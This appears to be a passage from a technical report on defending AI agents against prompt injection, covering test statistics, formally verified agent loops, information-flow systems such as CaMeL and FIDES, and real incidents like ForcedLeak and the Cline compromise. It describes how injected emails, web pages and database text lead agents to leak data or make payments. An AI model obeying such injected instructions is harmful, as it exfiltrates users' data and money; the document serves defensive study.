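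Proofs and tests can support each other in this way. An engineer who has proved most of a program correct may have good grounds for a high θ, and a modest number of tests without failures then adds a lot of confidence. It is hard to see what would justify a high θ for a language model, because that would mean believing that no successful injection exists.

### Why the failure rates of layers do not multiply

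Most products combine several defences, and multiplying their failure rates gives the combined rate only if they fail independently. Anthropic says auto mode's two parts do, because one acts on incoming text and the other on outgoing actions. With Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the browser attack's success rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, so it let through about one in 400 of the attacks that would have fooled the model. If it did the same for Opus 5, whose rate without auto mode is 3.70%, only one attempt in about 11,000 would succeed. The test of 129 scenarios, which had no failures, is far too small to establish a rate that low.

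The failures of two defences are not necessarily independent just because an attack has to get past both. Knight and Leveson tested the same assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately at two universities, and ran them all on a million inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than would be expected if failures were independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

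Suppose a defence has two layers. 90% of attacks are easy to stop, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are unusual, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, and multiplying the two rates suggests that 1% get past both. The true figure is 6.8%, even though neither layer affects the other, and nearly all of it comes from the unusual attacks. An attacker who knows which attacks are unusual will send only those, and 67% of them will succeed.

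The stronger coding attacker's results in Anthropic's September card allow a rough check on real layers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Successes removed by the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
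| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

If the probes failed independently of the model, they would remove about the same share of successful attacks for every model. They removed four fifths against Opus 5 but only one fifth against Sonnet 5, the hardest of the four to fool. Applying the Opus 5 reduction to Sonnet 5 would have predicted a success rate of 3.9%, a quarter of the true figure. This difference is what we would expect if the attacks that fool a resistant model are also the ones that look least like attacks, though part of it may have another cause, such as probes that vary from model to model.

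The probes were still worth having, because they cut successful attempts on Opus 5 by a factor of five. That would matter a great deal if an attacker could try only once, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

The only safe way to find the failure rate of a combination of defences is to attack them all together. But a good combination fails so rarely that even a large test may produce no failures.

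### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing in each trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

For each test query, the researchers use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its outputs to estimate how likely it is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger. As the number of queries grows, the largest probability tends to rise in a regular way. The researchers put the probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, fit a straight line to the highest ones, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

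Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of causing a failure, the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 3,000 chance. Nobody has yet seen a failure, but the trend suggests that a product with millions of users will soon receive a query that often causes one. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts based on such trends were useful for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical instructions.

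This improves on the 3/n rule because it can give warning before the first failure. But it assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, only in greater numbers. Someone who writes emails to defeat a particular assistant is a different source, and may start with a kind of email that the test never sampled. The method is better suited to predicting how often ordinary mail will confuse an assistant, or how well an attacker will do by repeatedly generating attacks in a way that the developer has already studied. An agent's failures can also involve several tool calls, so their probabilities take more work to estimate.

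### The case that measured rates are already low enough

Many users may not need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a million. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented the test without failures in July as a sign that the biggest security problem of AI agents may have been solved. The title overstates the result, but the argument behind it is serious.

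Progress has been fast. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 but only 3.70% against Opus 5. In a different browser test, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 1.4% of attempts against the earlier Opus 4.5, even with the improved safeguards Anthropic introduced for that model.

Attackers in laboratory tests also have advantages that most real attackers lack, and Anthropic points out that attackers who try repeatedly against a real target are more likely to be detected. The realistic alternative to an automatic safeguard is often human approval, and few of the developers in Anthropic's test refused a plainly dangerous command.

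The company with 10 attacks a month faces 120 a year. If the failure rate were 2.3%, fewer than three of them would succeed. If each successful attack cost $5,000, the company would lose about $14,000 a year. Its assistants would handle 1.2 million emails in that time, and saving one minute of work on each would save 20,000 hours. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the assistants would probably be worth using.

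The expected loss depends on the cost of a single successful attack. If one attack could cost $50 million, the same rate would mean an expected loss of about $138 million a year. The clean test would not be enough in that case, because the company would need evidence of a far lower rate than any test of this size could provide.

One attack may also harm many customers at once. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and all of them may use the same assistant. Suppose that 1% of attacks work, and that those work on every copy of the assistant. If a provider has a thousand customers and each attack reaches all of them, 99 attacks in 100 would harm nobody and the other would harm all thousand. The average is ten victims per attack, the same as if each customer had a separate 1% chance of being harmed, but a long record without failures would be much less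 reassuring. The harm from a successful attack depends on what the assistant is able to do afterwards, and ordinary software can limit that whatever the model's failure rate.

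## Proving things about the software around the model

Engineers can prove such a limit without knowing anything about the model. They assume that it may request any action at any time, as if the attacker had written all of its output, and prove that the software at the action boundary still enforces the limit. The proof holds whatever the model's failure rate, because it covers the case in which the model has failed.

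### The email assistant with an arbitrary model

The earlier proof about `send_if_approved` covered one function. A proof about the whole assistant must also cover the loop that calls it. In this simple version, the software accepts three kinds of request:

```python
while True:
    call = model(history)
    if call.tool == "read_inbox":
        result = fetch_messages()
    elif call.tool == "send":
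        result = send_if_approved(call.recipient, call.message)
    elif call.tool == "finish":
        return call.text
    else:
        result = "refused"
    history = history + [call, result]
```

**Specification.** Whatever `model` returns on each pass, mail goes only to addresses on the approved list.

**Proof.** Before the first pass, no mail has gone out. Suppose the rule has held up to some later pass, and let `call` have any value.

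- If it asks to read the inbox, the software fetches messages and sends nothing.
- If it asks to send, the earlier proof shows that any mail goes to a listed address.
- If it asks to finish, the loop ends.
- If it asks for anything else, the software refuses.

The rule therefore still holds after this pass, and by induction after every pass.

The proof does not depend on the model's weights or training, or on the contents of the inbox. An operator can therefore replace the model without repeating the proof, but would have to restart any count of clean trials.

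However, the model must have no other way to affect the outside world. If the window that displays the final summary also loads pictures from the web, each picture requires a request to somebody's server. That request can carry information, so data could leave without any call to `send`. Dongol gives image loading as an example of an effect that a deployment has to rule out.

Security engineers call this kind of component a reference monitor, a term J. P. Anderson used in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* uses these three requirements as a checklist for software that controls an agent's tool calls.

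### PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a deliberately small framework for building agents. A developer arranges the agent's steps in a graph, and the result of each step determines which one runs next. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) report what they believe is the first deductive verification (verification by logical proof) of an agent framework.

Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represented the language model as a method with no body, declared only to return a value of the type `Action`, which has four variants. Dafny has no other information about the method, so it accepts a proof only if the proof works for every value of that type. They call this treating the model as an unconstrained oracle.

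They proved that the framework enforces three rules:

- The agent reads only files inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a set number of steps.

Like the proof for seL4, this one matches every step of the actual program, here the framework's loop, with a step that an abstract description allows. An action that the framework refuses counts as a step with no effect. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the tested agents, and then translated the verified code into Python.

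Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, so Moon and Varshney had the models write the safety rules without seeing the code. They also damaged each proof on purpose and checked that Dafny then rejected it.

These checks missed one kind of error. In a comparison run, the model could see the code, and the template for the rules had no field for one of the agent's important effects. The model left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field was automatically true. The same error would occur in the email assistant if a rule required every address in the log of sent mail to be on the approved list, but the program never wrote to the log. Dafny would correctly accept the proof, but nothing would limit where the mail goes.

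The three PocketFlow rules would not stop the email assistant from writing to a stranger either, because they check which tool the model calls, not the arguments it passes. The method can express a rule about recipients, since it covers any property of the actions, their arguments and the state of the system. But whether a summary is truthful depends on what the text means, so the method cannot express a rule that requires truthful summaries.

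The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out very little, because that one action can do almost anything. Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect passes through the verified loop. They recommend a sandbox, which confines the whole program, in case a bug in Python or the operating system lets an effect bypass the loop.

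### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

A fixed list of recipients is crude because it blocks a harmless reminder to a new address but allows the assistant to send Ben's private letters to Ana. A finer rule needs to account for where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps track of both. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example much like this one. The user asks the assistant to find Ben's new address in his last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

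1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Ben")
address = ask_second_model("Find Ben's new address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="We meet tomorrow")
```

2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels to it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, describes these as a record of the value's sources and of the people who may read it.
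3. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. This model has no tools, so an injection can change its answer but cannot make it call anything. The interpreter passes the email's labels on to `address`, because one came from the other.
4. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy. This is ordinary code that receives the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. The address came from text that an outsider could have written, so the policy might allow the call only if the address is already known or the user approves it.

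The attacker cannot add a step that forwards the inbox, because the planning model finished the program before the system fetched the mail. Willison had proposed the same division between two models in 2023, called Dual LLM. The CaMeL paper pointed out that, in that design, an injection could still make the second model return the attacker's address, and the unchanged plan would send the message there. The labels and the policy check are meant to prevent this.

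*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, the agent resisted every attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop, but it used almost three times as many tokens.

Dongol notes that CaMeL's developers argued that its design makes it secure but did not formally prove it. They also demonstrated two indirect leaks. Labels that follow data can miss information revealed by a program's decisions. For example, a program might send "yes" if a private note mentions a merger and "no" otherwise. Neither word is secret, but the recipient learns whether the note mentions a merger. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. This should prevent such leaks, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

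### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels but does not fix the whole plan in advance. Its model chooses each tool call after the previous one returns, as in an ordinary agent, but the software replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable. The model can therefore pass an email to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on what the email says, a second model can answer a question about it in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, limits the attacker's influence to one bit. If the main model reads the untrusted text itself, the policy can block any consequential action it requests afterwards.

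Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a standard attack, leaving out the fixed-form answers. An ordinary agent without policies fell for the attack 152 times. With policies switched on, no attack succeeded against FIDES, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted three. But the policies also cut the share of tasks the ordinary agent completed from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four groups of tasks. FIDES completed 50% with policies on. Its lead over the ordinary agent doubled, from about 8 percentage points to 16, when both used o1, a stronger model. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

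### PlanTERS and the reference agent

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES settles which disclosures count as leaks. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. The comparison uses pairs of possible secrets:

If an injection lets the attacker tell secret s₁ from secret s₂, then some input to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart.

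An agent that meets this condition for every pair is *relatively secure*. This test allows the assistant that answers meeting requests to reveal the user's free times under an injection too. But if an injection makes the assistant add a password reset code to its reply, it is insecure, because no meeting request would have obtained the code.

The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, and does so when the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The timing is critical. Dongol examined an agent that reads an email, then reads a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send. An injection in the email can send the secret before the fence takes effect. Moving the fence to just after the email is still too late, because an injection could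 send data that was already in the agent's memory. The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call, that the secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages.

A fence also stops an assistant from replying to an email it has just read, unless the monitor leaves the email tool available. Dongol therefore also considers user approval, and finds that the result depends heavily on what the user approves. If the user approves one use of the email tool, an injection can use that approval to send a message containing private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. If the user approves the exact message, only that message can be sent. Even then, an attacker who can measure when it arrives may learn whether some private value is identical to the message.

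Dongol gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdicts on the other six depend on conditions such as whether the attacker can see which requests the monitor refused. Isabelle, a proof checker, confirmed about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs, many of which Dongol produced with Anthropic's Claude Code. A verdict of "secure" often covers only the one attack in the example, so the ten secure verdicts do not show that those agents stop every injection.

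PlanTERS also covers only leaks, so paying a false invoice would pass if it revealed nothing. The framework requires a fixed plan, which rules out agents whose model chooses every call. The email assistant described at the start of the report is such an agent, so its developers would have to redesign it before they could use PlanTERS.

An agent can also meet the definition despite a serious leak. Suppose an assistant's job is to tell callers whether their guess at a four-digit code is right, and an injection makes it reveal the whole code. For any two codes, some guess would have told them apart, so the agent counts as relatively secure, even though an honest caller might have needed thousands of guesses. Dongol points this out and offers a stricter definition that rules out this leak.

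### Harm within the rules

An attacker who cannot make the agent break its rules can still corrupt its output. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the second model return an empty summary. The assistant still calls the right tools in the right order, but the user misses the day's news. A policy that blocked any message derived from untrusted text would block accurate summaries too. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from its goals.

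Permitted actions can also be harmful in themselves. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules for tool calls and verifies the rules before the agent runs. It reduced the recorded success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from between 44% and 47%, depending on the model, to zero. But injected payments still went to people the user had paid before, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks. In the travel tasks, one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, because the written policy did not forbid it.

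Such cases are more common when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task requires. *Sapien* (2026) tests a policy engine that takes account of the agent's earlier actions, assuming that an attacker controls every model call that reads untrusted text. The engine blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. On another benchmark, where the attacks targeted tools that the user's task needed, it blocked only 64.6% of 212. Of the attacks that got through there, 84% depended on the meaning of some text, which a fixed rule cannot judge. The other 16% got through because the engine had written a looser rule than it could have.

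Whether a policy stops an attack can depend on how detailed the policy is. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports 19 attacks that sent unauthorised web requests. A policy that listed only the permitted websites stopped the five that went to other sites but none of the 14 that misused a permitted one. When the policy also listed the permitted operations on each site, it stopped all 19, and the agent still completed all of its ordinary tasks.

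A plan can also leave an attacker choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Nobody knows in advance what the screen will show, so the planning model writes branches for different possibilities. An attacker who controls part of the screen cannot add a branch, but may be able to influence which one runs. The system therefore checks its readings of the screen for signs of an attack and stops if it finds any.

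### Mistakes in policies and approvals

Whoever writes the policies can make mistakes. One attack got past NOMOS because a rule was weaker than the written clause it was supposed to enforce, and verification cannot catch such an error unless someone has stated the clause exactly. Labels can be wrong too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, and that a user can be tricked into pasting an attacker's text into a request.

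If a language model writes the policy, the guarantee depends on a model again. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a system that fixes its policy before the agent encounters any attack. If the policy is sound, even an attacker who knows it can only make the agent take actions the policy allows. When a language model selected the policy, adaptive attackers got past it in about 10% of banking scenarios, but in none of the scenarios in the other three groups.

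Many designs leave the difficult cases to the user. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that frequent approval requests tire people out, and Willison worries about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Even professional software developers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. An approval screen that shows the exact recipient and message at least gives the user something to check, and according to Dongol's analysis, it also prevents an injection from using the approval for something else.

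### Agents that give instructions to other agents

A guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with a fixed plan but no further policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted text in the database.

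The first two agents' plans did not change. But the coordinating agent put the summary in the same message as its instructions, and the notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the attacker's text before writing the plan, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached, much as a parameterised query separates a command from a customer's name. They tested the fix with five models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks, although the drop was small for the strongest models.

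The low rate of 0.2% shows that the gap was hard to exploit with the benchmark's attacks, but it may still have been unsafe to leave open. A fixed recipient list in the notification agent would also have stopped the leak, because it does not depend on labels that can get lost on the way.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

If a proof and its assumptions are correct, no attacker can break the proven rule, however long they try. An adaptive test of such a defence is therefore a search for a false assumption, a weak policy or a harm that the policy allows.

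*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, published in June 2026, reports a small test of this kind. It concerns Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can update them during the task, so the researchers aimed their attack at that model. They ran the test three times on part of AgentDojo, with an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded:

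| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was a single template written by hand, far weaker than the automated searches that broke the 12 defences. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the attack less effective on the agent. The result is encouraging evidence about one defence, but the researchers say that a stronger attack, or one that uses only authorised actions, might still succeed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many model calls.

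Results were less favourable when *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to agents that type commands into a computer. Across 200 combinations of attack and task per model, neither adaptation measurably improved security. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. Broad permissions may explain the result, which fits Moon and Varshney's warning about interfaces that accept any command.

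The best result against adaptive attacks comes from a narrower rule. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested whether attackers could extract secrets planted in a model's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed every secret within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually did too. A check in ordinary code stopped all 15,000 attacks, but it only had to keep those secrets out of the output.

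### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Another paper on agent security proposes designs for agents that, in its own words, "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). This limit matters more when a user asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox than when the user asks it to pay a particular bill, because the request to pay the bill already determines most of the plan.

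AgentDojo contains few tasks of the open-ended kind. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 new tasks that all do, and that also require the agent to follow some helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. They then ran 560 tests with a standard attack:

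| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed without attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed without attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

DRIFT makes an initial plan but lets a second component approve changes to it. It kept more of the agent's usefulness than Progent or CaMeL, but still lost a large part of it.

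CaMeL's zeros are less surprising given that Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way of dealing with unexpected steps. A real inbox contains a mixture of tasks, so CaMeL's completion rate there would probably fall between 0% and the 77% it achieved on AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign, the trained model that adaptive attackers had beaten in 96% of AgentDojo scenarios, completed 55% of the new tasks, with an attack success rate of 9%. An operator who needs flexibility may therefore prefer a defence with no guarantee, at least for actions that cannot do much damage.

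The choice can differ between actions. The email assistant could read and summarise freely, with only its model's own protection, while ordinary code restricts payments and outgoing mail. This would keep a proved limit on the most serious mistakes without requiring a fixed plan for everything else, though the assistant could still produce a misleading summary.

### From prototypes to products

Operators can add some of these controls to an existing agent. Progent can run between the agent and its tools without any change to the agent, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* describes adding such controls as a solved problem, at least in prototype. CaMeL and FIDES require more work, because the developer has to replace the part of the agent that plans its actions. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and Moon and Varshney's verified version of PocketFlow runs as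 ordinary Python.

The results for these systems come from benchmarks and test runs, which do not show how carefully customers would write policies or how soon they would switch off a control that kept blocking their work. Products already on sale also check tool calls before carrying them out, but the check may be a trained model, as in Anthropic's auto mode. Such a check can stop a harmful call after the main model has failed, but the only evidence of how often it does so comes from testing.

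## How to treat an unproved defence before anything has gone wrong

Suppose the email assistant has run for a year, protected only by a well-trained model and a filter, and its operator knows of no successful attack. The operator could leave the assistant as it is, trust it with more, or restrict it. The year's record is evidence about the defence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the defence would fail.

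### Two defences with the same average loss

A provider looks after 1,000 accounts, and attackers target each of them once a year. The provider might have either of these defences:

- Defence A fails in 1% of attacks, independently each time.
- Defence B stops every attack until someone finds a bypass, and then fails for every account. The chance that someone finds one is 1% each year.

A and B both lose an average of 10 accounts a year. Under A, each of the 1,000 attacks has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. Under B, there is a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 accounts, and otherwise none are lost. The chance of a year without losses is therefore 99% under B, but 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, under A. If the provider had thought A and B equally likely, one year without losses would change the odds to about 23,000 to 1 in favour of B.

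The provider would soon learn A's failure rate from experience. It would lose between 4 and 16 accounts in about 19 years out of 20, so if each loss cost $5,000, it could budget roughly $50,000 a year. B would cost nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 million in the other, and the provider would have no good way to check the 1% figure. If the true chance were 10%, the average annual loss would be ten times greater, but 90% of years would still pass without a loss.

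The same bypass works on every account, so 1,000 accounts that survive a year give only one observation of B. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, even ten years without an incident would be compatible with a chance as high as 26% a year.

A real defence can both fail at random and have a bypass that a skilled attacker could find. Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would be only about one in 400. The challenge is therefore good evidence that the assistant rarely fails at random, but Willison points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still find a bypass.

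### Incidents that nobody notices

So far we have assumed that the provider notices every loss. If it notices only a tenth of them, a year without a known loss has a probability of 37% under A, and the odds in favour of B fall from 23,000:1 to less than 3:1. To rule out A by the usual 5% standard, the provider would have to notice about 30% of its losses.

Leaks are easy to miss, because the owner of a copied document still has the original. Employees may also have reasons not to report them. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. An employee who runs a malicious file during a job interview can report it only by admitting to looking for another job. Segal advises companies to promise in advance that they will not punish such employees. The same promise would make it easier for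 someone to report a leak after connecting the email assistant to an account against company rules.

An operator can estimate how many leaks it misses by staging harmless ones and counting how many its staff or monitoring software report. A clean record is much stronger evidence if the operator caught 18 of 20 staged leaks than if it has never checked.

### Attackers who wait for a valuable target

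The chance that someone finds a bypass also depends on how much there is to steal. Suppose finding one takes $100,000 worth of work. If each of the 1,000 accounts exposes $50, an attacker can gain at most $50,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. After a year without incident, the provider decides the assistant is safe and lets it handle $500 per account. An attacker can now gain up to $500,000, so the first year's record is little evidence that the second year will be safe.

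Someone may already have found a bypass and be waiting for the accounts to become more valuable, because using it would alert the provider. The record would then stay clean even though the defence no longer works. A clean record is stronger evidence that the defence works if the assistant has guarded something valuable for a long time and attackers knew about it.

### Attacks in the wild in 2026

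Several attacks in 2026 took place outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, a fake page of software documentation told coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. The other promoted an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers needed only websites that agents would find through a search.

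Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 models, and four of the models made the payment. Two rated the false DeBank site as legitimate, but none did when the agent also had the real site for comparison. These tests do not show how many real agents paid, and a victim might never notice a loss of $3.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Established companies have used injections too. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions, as a measure against abuse of its services. The company promised in December to stop.

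Cline, which makes a coding agent, used another AI agent to sort public bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that anyone who filed a report could take control of the sorting agent and use it to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Willison writes that Cline did not deal with Khan's report promptly, and an anonymous attacker then published an altered version. It only installed another program, OpenClaw, but the attacker could have done much worse. Once Khan had reported the flaw, the absence of earlier attacks was no longer a reason to trust the defence.

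Demonstrations like Khan's are common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within about ten days in July. A count of incidents does not include these demonstrations.

Some incidents hardly involve deceiving the model. In June, Willison noted that hackers had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support agent to link the accounts to a new email address. He blamed Meta for giving the agent the power to do that.

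These reports show that attackers are already looking for agents to exploit, including agents that can make payments. None of the reports gives the number of agents that encountered an attack, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, an attacker could submit text through a company's public enquiry form. The text would stay in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, and the agent would then send customer data to an outside server.

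Salesforce kept a list of trusted web domains that data could be sent to. But one domain's registration had expired, and Noma's researchers bought the domain for about $5.

ForcedLeak resembles Defence B. The restriction could have worked perfectly while the domain had its original owner, but once the registration lapsed, anyone could defeat it by buying the domain for a few dollars. Monitoring would have shown only ordinary traffic to a trusted destination. Even a proof that data went only to listed domains would have remained valid, because the false assumption was about who owned them. Somebody could have checked who owned the domains in a few minutes, without knowing anything about the model.

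### Whether prompt injection played a part in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its internal AI tools in the process. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describe the company's findings.

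The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a malicious version of a developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, a second engineer downloaded a malicious coding test during a fake job interview, and Binance's security software missed it. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two more developers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to make Binance's signing service authorise the withdrawals.

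Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but neither account mentions prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have used the tool with that employee's permissions, or they may have planted text for it to read. The published facts do not show which happened, so the theft is not evidence about defences against prompt injection. Segal considers the use of the victim's own AI the only new element and attributes the rest to conventional methods, helped by an overly broad deployment permission.

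The signing service acted as a confused deputy. The day after the theft, Binance reported in its *Security Incident Update* no evidence that its private keys had leaked. The attackers did not need the keys because the service signed the withdrawals for them.

Binance knew before the theft that it was a target. It had stopped 57 attempts in 2026 that it linked to North Korea, which denies any role in the theft. It had also known since June that someone had reached its wallet team. There is no public evidence that it knew of a weakness in the AI tool, but it could have prepared for a theft without knowing how one would begin. Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the attack.

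### Minimising the expected loss

One way to decide whether to rely on an unproved defence is to compare the average yearly loss from successful attacks with the yearly benefit of using the agent. Suppose a payment agent would save a company $200,000 a year in staff time, its defence resembles B, and a successful attack would cost $5 million. By this comparison, the agent is worth using if the chance of such an attack is below 4% a year.

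This works well if the company knows the chance. The company would need more than 70 years without an incident to show, from that record alone and at 95% confidence, that the chance is below 4%. It could use test results and expert judgement instead, but two reasonable experts might estimate 1% and 10%, and the decision would depend on which one the company believed.

Average losses can also mislead a provider that could not survive the worst case. Defences A and B have the same average loss, but a provider with $1 million in reserve could pay for A's losses every year, while a single failure of B would bankrupt it. The provider can give ruinous losses extra weight in its calculation, but it still needs an estimate of how likely they are.

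### Capping the damage

Another approach is to assume that the defence will fail and limit the damage. O'Reilly advises operators to list every action an agent can take, sort the actions by their worst possible result, and use ordinary code to restrict the most dangerous ones. David C recommends planning for an attacker who can use the agent's tools directly. He also passes on a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that, while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person.

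Suppose the company lets its payment agent pay established suppliers at their known accounts, but caps payments to all other accounts at a total of $2,000 a week. If an attacker controlled the agent for a year without anyone noticing, payments to those other accounts would cost the company at most $104,000. The agent saves $200,000 a year, so the company would come out ahead even if this happened every year, and it no longer needs to know whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10%.

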